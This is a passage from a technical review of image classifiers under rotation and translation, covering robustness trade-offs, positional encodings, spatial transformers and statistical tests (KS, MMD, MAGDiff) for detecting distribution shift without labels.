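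Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and equivariant networks on wider and wider ranges of rotation and translation, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the range grew, the networks' predictions changed less under random transformations but more under pixel attacks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of any angle, an attack limited to 2/255 per pixel changed over half of the predictions. Conversely, networks trained against stronger pixel attacks became less consistent under rotation and translation, and this also happened with a second method of adversarial training.

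The size of the trade-off is less clear. Kamath and colleagues trained a network on translated images and then against pixel attacks. The network lost what it had gained on translation, but it may simply have forgotten its earlier training. Tramèr and Boneh trained against several kinds of change at once and found only a moderate trade-off.

Engstrom and colleagues' results also suggest that pixel training has a modest drawback on CIFAR-10. Their pixel-trained network was 12.5 points less accurate than the standard one under random rotation, but nearly all of that gap was also present on unaltered photographs. There seems to be a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but a network can have a fair amount of both if it trains on both kinds of perturbation together.

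### Positional encodings in vision transformers

Vision transformers also skip positions because they divide the image into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every square, and at that size only one whole-pixel shift in 256 lines the old squares up exactly with new ones. The transformer would otherwise treat the squares as an unordered collection, so a positional encoding is added to mark each square's place. Moving or rotating an object therefore changes both the contents of its squares and their position markers.

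In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared the usual learned positional encoding with one based on the similarity between image patches. They trained small transformers only on upright images and tested them on images rotated by fixed angles. The digits were computer-drawn in a serif font, so they are cleaner than MNIST's.

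| Accuracy (%) | Similarity-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 15° | 86.2 | 66.3 |
| Digits, 30° | 56.9 | 34.4 |
| Digits, 90° | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), 15° | 64.56 | 58.21 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), 30° | 23.84 | 32.84 |

The new encoding helps at small angles but hurts at 30° for clothing and at 45° for a set of simple shapes. Even the better results are low for such easy images. Santomauro and colleagues also prove that a small rotation can change the encoding only a little, but in their proof the rotation applies to the list of numbers that represents each square. Turning the picture instead moves parts of the image from one square to another, so the proof doesn't explain the experiments.

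Positional encodings can also make a network more robust. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained transformers with and without them. Under heavy JPEG compression, a transformer without encoding lost about 66% of its accuracy, compared with about 43% for learned or fixed additive encodings and about 30% for rotary encoding, which puts position into the comparison between squares. Mannes makes no claim about rotation or translation, where a strong tie to fixed places could well do harm.

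DINOv2's features depend on position. *What DINO saw* found that a linear formula could predict a square's position from its features with an R² of 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect prediction. This held even for microscope images of materials that look the same in every direction. Replacing the position encoding with one that depends only on the distance between squares, and then training the model further, made the features more uniform and kept most of the accuracy at labelling regions. The paper doesn't test whether this helps the model classify moved or rotated objects.

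### Learning to straighten the image

Another repair corrects the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Jaderberg and colleagues' spatial transformer does this. It can be hard to train because it predicts the six numbers of the affine formula directly, and some combinations of them squash the whole image into a line.

Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, adapted the idea to vision transformers. Their module predicts rotation, zoom, shear, translation and reflection separately and keeps each within set limits, so the image can't collapse. It reuses the classifier's first layers and adds only about 2% more trainable weights. It predicts a range of plausible angles instead of a single one, then averages the classifier's outputs over several draws from that range.

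They tested the module on digits with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The classifier was 98.87% accurate on ordinary digits and 52.95% accurate on rotated ones. Adding the module in front, without changing the classifier, raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.10% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by about 2 percentage points. For a typical digit class, the module corrected about 96% of the classifier's errors, and in every class it introduced errors in at most 9% of the images that had been classified correctly. The predicted range of angles tended to be wider for images that the classifier still got wrong, so it could help flag doubtful cases.

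Plain augmentation is a tougher comparison, since it was enough for Lindner and colleagues' network to reach 98.7% on a more varied set of transformed digits. Schmidt and colleagues made the comparison themselves on two small collections of moth photographs, rotated, shrunk and sheared:

| Accuracy (%) | European moths | Ecuadorian moths |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 90.2 | 61.7 |
| Augmentation only | 95.1 | 70.7 |
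| Augmentation and the new module | 95.4 to 96.5 | 72.5 to 72.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from augmentation, and the module adds between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Results were mixed on 12 sets of medical images without added transformations. Accuracy on the smallest set, of breast ultrasound scans, fell from 92.31% to 84.74% or lower. Correcting the input makes most sense when retraining the classifier is impractical.

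### Training for consistent evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, start from the observation that a network can give the same answer to a picture and its rotated copy while relying on different parts of it. Attribution methods try to identify the parts that a prediction depends on. Jiao and colleagues use one of them to make a training target:

1. They divide a photograph into regions and add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best supports the network's prediction.
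2. They stop when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.
3. They transform the photograph, for example by flipping it, and work out where the chosen regions have moved to.
4. They train the network to rank those regions highest in the transformed photograph, in the same order, alongside its ordinary training on labels.

On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on transformed photographs by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and by 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell by up to 0.30 points. The evidence the network used became more consistent, with a stability score for a vision transformer rising from 0.14 to 0.27 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. That consistency may help people who need to check how a model reached its prediction, but the method has so far barely improved accuracy on transformed images.

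## Detecting the change without labels

Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires the correct label for every test image, but a system that reads forms or sorts photographs usually gets no labels in daily use. Its operators can only compare a batch of new images with old ones like those used in training, and check whether both come from the same distribution.

Statisticians phrase this as a test of the null hypothesis p(x) = q(x), where p is the distribution of the old images and q that of the new ones. The test detects a change when the two sets differ by more than chance could plausibly explain. It uses the whole batch because a single digit with a 15° tilt means little, since some people write that way, but a thousand digits that all lean to one side suggest that somebody scanned the paper crooked.

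### Comparing two sets of images

Rabanser and colleagues studied a procedure with three steps:

1. Reduce every old and new image to a few numbers.
2. For each of these numbers, compare the old images' values with the new images' values in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test.
3. Tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests, and raise an alarm if any test still passes it.

"Failing Loudly" compares several ways of reducing each image to a short list of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the weighted sums of pixels that vary most, and sparse random projection uses random sums instead. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Each of these methods reduced an image to 32 numbers. The ten class scores after softmax, which the classifier already computes, worked best overall.

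Earlier work proved that a classifier's output scores can reveal label shift if its errors meet a certain condition. The proof doesn't cover rotation or translation, so only experiments support using the scores to detect them. Many different images can produce the same ten scores, so a geometric shift could in principle leave the scores unchanged.

The KS test compares two lists of values. Let F_old(z) be the share of old images with a value of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for the new images. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

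Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, if 80% of the old images but only 68% of the new ones score 0.001 or less for class 7, the gap at that point is 0.12. The test uses only the order of the values, so it can detect a change in tiny scores that would never alter the classifier's answer.

If each of the ten tests had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in 40% of ordinary batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a p-value threshold of 0.005 for each class score. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, a gap then has to reach about 0.077 to raise an alarm. With 100 of each, it has to reach about 0.245, so the gap of 0.12 would raise an alarm only in the larger comparison.

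A small affected fraction δ makes detection much harder. If F_moved describes the transformed images alone and the other new images resemble the old ones, then

F_new(z) − F_old(z) = δ (F_moved(z) − F_old(z))

When only 10% of the images are transformed (δ = 10%), the gap can't exceed 0.1 except by chance, however strong the transformation is. An operator who compares batches of 100 images would almost never get an alarm. Yet translating a tenth of the digits would lower the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's simple network by about 4 points.

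### Detection rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and used its class scores on the validation images as the old values. They ran the tests on 10 to 10,000 test images and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. Each percentage in the table covers 30 runs (two datasets, three affected fractions and five splits), so one run changes it by about 3 points.

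| Shift detected by class scores (%) | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image shift | 0 | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Medium image shift | 30 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Large image shift | 30 | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Small Gaussian noise | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0 | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Large Gaussian noise | 17 | 63 | 87 | 100 |

Small noise was practically undetectable. The test detected it in only three of 30 runs (10%), and the test allows false alarms in up to 5%. The affected fraction mattered as much as the formula suggests. Averaged over all the kinds of shift tested, the test detected the shift from 1,000 images in 54% of cases when it affected a tenth of the images, 72% when it affected half and 84% when it affected all of them.

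Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the study. They reran KS tests on the raw pixels, KS tests after a random projection, and a kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which considers all the numbers together. MMD gives each pair of images a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the images get further apart, and then computes

MMD² = (average similarity among old images) + (average among new images) − 2 × (average between old and new)

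The result is close to zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The program repeatedly shuffles the old and new images together and recalculates the result to see how large it can be by chance.

Pullu and colleagues' detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The largest differences were about 14 points, both for random projections, and they couldn't fully explain one of them. The original measurements therefore hold up well for these three methods. The reproduction left out the class scores, so it doesn't confirm the rates in the table above.

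For the image shift, Pullu and colleagues pooled both datasets and all three tiers. The median p-values of the pixel KS test and MMD fell below 0.05 with 200 or more images when the shift affected every image, and with 500 or more when it affected half. When it affected a tenth, no test reached a median below 0.05 at any sample size.

With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every case on MNIST where an image shift came together with a change in the mix of classes, but only about 60% of such cases on CIFAR-10. The centring of MNIST digits probably explains much of this difference. Pixels near the edge of the frame are blank in almost every ordinary digit, so ink there stands out. A CIFAR-10 pixel can take almost any value, and moving the photograph mostly replaces one piece of scenery with another.

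### Whether geometric shifts are easier to detect than noise

At 1,000 images, class scores detected small, medium and large geometric shifts in 70%, 90% and 97% of cases, and the three levels of noise in 10%, 23% and 87%. The levels of the two kinds of shift aren't matched in strength, so these rates don't show that geometric shifts are inherently easier to detect.

Which change is easier to detect also depends on the detector. Rabanser and colleagues reduced the images with an untrained autoencoder and applied MMD. With 1,000 images, this detected large noise in every run but the large image shift in only 87% of runs. In the reproduction, the pixel KS test needed 50 images to detect noise that affected every image and 200 to detect the image shift, while MMD needed 1,000 for the noise and 200 for the image shift.

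Noise should be easy for the pixel KS test to detect on MNIST because a corner pixel is 0 in practically every digit. Even faint noise makes that pixel positive in about half the images, so the gap between its old and new distributions is about 0.5. Noise this faint hardly changes the classifier's scores.

Class scores aren't always better at detecting an image shift than noise, either. In tests by Arnal and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 200 images and half of them transformed, class scores detected noise of intensity IV (out of VI) in 63% of trials and an image shift of intensity IV in 11%. On MNIST the figures were 58% and 50%. They had tuned the intensities to suit their comparison, so these results don't show that noise is easier to detect. A fairer comparison would match the shifts by how much they reduce accuracy, then measure how many images a detector needs for each.

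### What the class scores leave out

Wijaya and colleagues trained a network to name the shape (square, ellipse or heart) in simple computer-drawn pictures, and it was right on every held-out picture. They then added or removed test pictures to change the mix of positions or sizes, without changing the shapes. Tests on the network's final answers never detected the change, and tests on its class scores detected it only in some cases, with large samples. Tests using PCA or random projections did better when the mix of positions changed.

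A network trained to name shapes probably keeps only the information it needs for that. Making a classifier more tolerant of translation also makes its scores change less when the images move, so the scores become less useful for detecting the movement. An operator who cares only about accuracy may not mind, but one who wants to know that a camera has slipped needs a different detector.

Their own method trains a network to predict named features of the picture, including its shape, scale, rotation and position, and runs a test on each one. The program can then report which feature changed most, using each feature's share of the total test statistic:

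score of feature i = t_i / (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_k)

On translated pictures, the method correctly ranked horizontal and vertical position highest. It needs training images with all these features labelled, which is easy for computer-drawn shapes and much harder for photographs. Its network also got the rotation, one of 40 possible angles, exactly right only 52% of the time.

MAGDiff, the method of Arnal and colleagues, needs no extra labels or training. It uses the connections inside the existing classifier, usually those of its last layer:

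1. For one image, multiply each connection's weight by the value that enters it. This gives a table of numbers for the image.
2. Average these tables over training images of each class, to get ten typical tables.
3. Measure the distance from the image's table to each typical table. These ten distances replace the ten class scores.
4. Run the same KS tests with the same correction.

The next table gives the share of trials in which each method detected an image shift of intensity IV when half the images were transformed. Intensity IV means something different on each dataset, so the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows aren't comparable.

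| Image shift detected (%) | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, class scores | 15.5 | 50.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| MNIST, MAGDiff | 78.5 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, class scores | 6.7 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MAGDiff | 16.1 | 39.9 | 88.2 | 99.9 |

MAGDiff needed far fewer images on both datasets, presumably because it uses information that the classifier discards just before its output. Using layers further from the output helped a little more on MNIST, where average detection over all the settings rose from 51.9% for the last layer to 56.4% for the third from last. Detection with class scores averaged 25.1%.

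Part of the gap on MNIST may arise because the KS test is evidently much stricter than it has to be. At the two weakest intensities, with 100 images, the test on class scores raised an alarm in 0.0% and 0.1% of trials, although it is allowed to raise false alarms in up to 5%. Setting the threshold by shuffling the images, as for MMD, might recover some of the lost sensitivity but would take more computing.

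### Monitoring a stream of images

All these tests reuse the old images each time they check a new batch. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, store a summary of them instead and check the most recent images, called a window, against it. They measure the network's confidence on an image by the entropy of its class scores. Entropy is low, and confidence high, when one class gets nearly all the probability.

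From the old images, they choose ten confidence thresholds. For each threshold j they calculate a share b_j of ordinary images that should pass it, as a lower limit that holds with high probability. In a new window they count the share c_j that actually passes, and average the shortfalls:

V = (1/10) Σ_j max(0, b_j − c_j)

The method raises an alarm if V is significantly above zero. Each check took about 0.0005 seconds, while KS tests on class scores took 95 seconds with a million old images.

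The tests used ImageNet photographs, rotated by 5° to 25° or zoomed out to 90%, 70% or 50%. The mildest zoom lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.8 points. The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a shifted window a higher alarm value than an ordinary one, where 50% is guessing. For the mildest zoom, the new method scored 81% with windows of 50 images and 76% with 200, while the KS tests on class scores scored 61% and 91%. With 1,000 images, both scored 100%. The results come from only 15 random splits, which probably explains why the new method scored lower with 200 images than with 50.

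With windows of 50, the new method averaged 95% over all the shifts, including noise and adversarial examples, against 87% for the same network. It is the better choice when an alarm has to come quickly. But V counts only falls in confidence, so no number of upside-down sixes would raise an alarm if the network confidently read them as nines.

### Shifts that harm and shifts that don't

An alarm doesn't mean that the classifier is making more mistakes. Under a mild blur, the classifier that Arnal and colleagues trained on MNIST lost hardly any accuracy, yet MAGDiff could still detect the change reliably. The way samples are drawn can also cause an alarm. When Pullu and colleagues monitored a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer, their column-by-column KS test raised an alarm at every position, including those where they had changed nothing. Their sampling method had made identifier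 columns look different.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to judge harm with a few labels:

1. Train a second network, the domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones, using half of each set.
2. Run it on the other half. If it beats guessing by more than chance allows, the two sets differ.
3. Rank the new images by how confidently the domain classifier calls them new.
4. Have a person label the images at the top of the ranking, and compare the original classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on old images.

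They tried this on MNIST with the medium image shift. Most of the detectors raised an alarm, and detection based on class scores needed the fewest images. The classifier's true accuracy fell further below normal as δ rose. Its accuracy on the top-ranked images was also far below normal, so they counted the shift as harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues report that the procedure needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are test images and still approximates the true accuracy well. The approximation seems doubtful when δ is small, because the ranking picks the images that changed most. Suppose a tenth of the digits are translated and the classifier gets 56% of those right. Its accuracy on the whole batch is about 95%, but a perfect ranking would put only translated digits at the top, and labelling those would give an estimate of 56%. Labelling 100 random images would take the same effort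 as labelling the 100 top-ranked ones and give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of about 2 points. The ranking is more useful for showing an operator what has changed.

The domain classifier also needs many images. With 100 test images it detected 21% of all the shifts, compared with 47% for class scores. With 10,000 images it detected 67%, compared with 79%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They took the images from 0° to 175° as the old data and those from 180° to 355° as the new. Their tests found a clear difference between the two halves, and none when they shuffled all the angles together. But the classifier did as well on the new half as on the old, so the shift was harmless. The classifier can probably tell the 100 objects apart by colours that are the same from every angle.

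The slanted sixes in MNIST's original training set are another harmless shift. Rabanser and colleagues noticed them because the domain classifier ranked many sixes among its most unusual digits. They found the slant by subtracting the average six of one set from the average six of the other. The KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ (5% divided by the 784 pixels).

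They chose the sixes after seeing the ranking, which makes a low p-value more likely. Even multiplied by ten, for the ten digits they could have picked, the p-value is still more than 20,000 times smaller than the threshold. But the difference is small and hard to see by eye. With about 6,000 sixes in one set and 1,000 in the other, a p-value this low corresponds to a gap of only about 0.12 at the most affected pixel.
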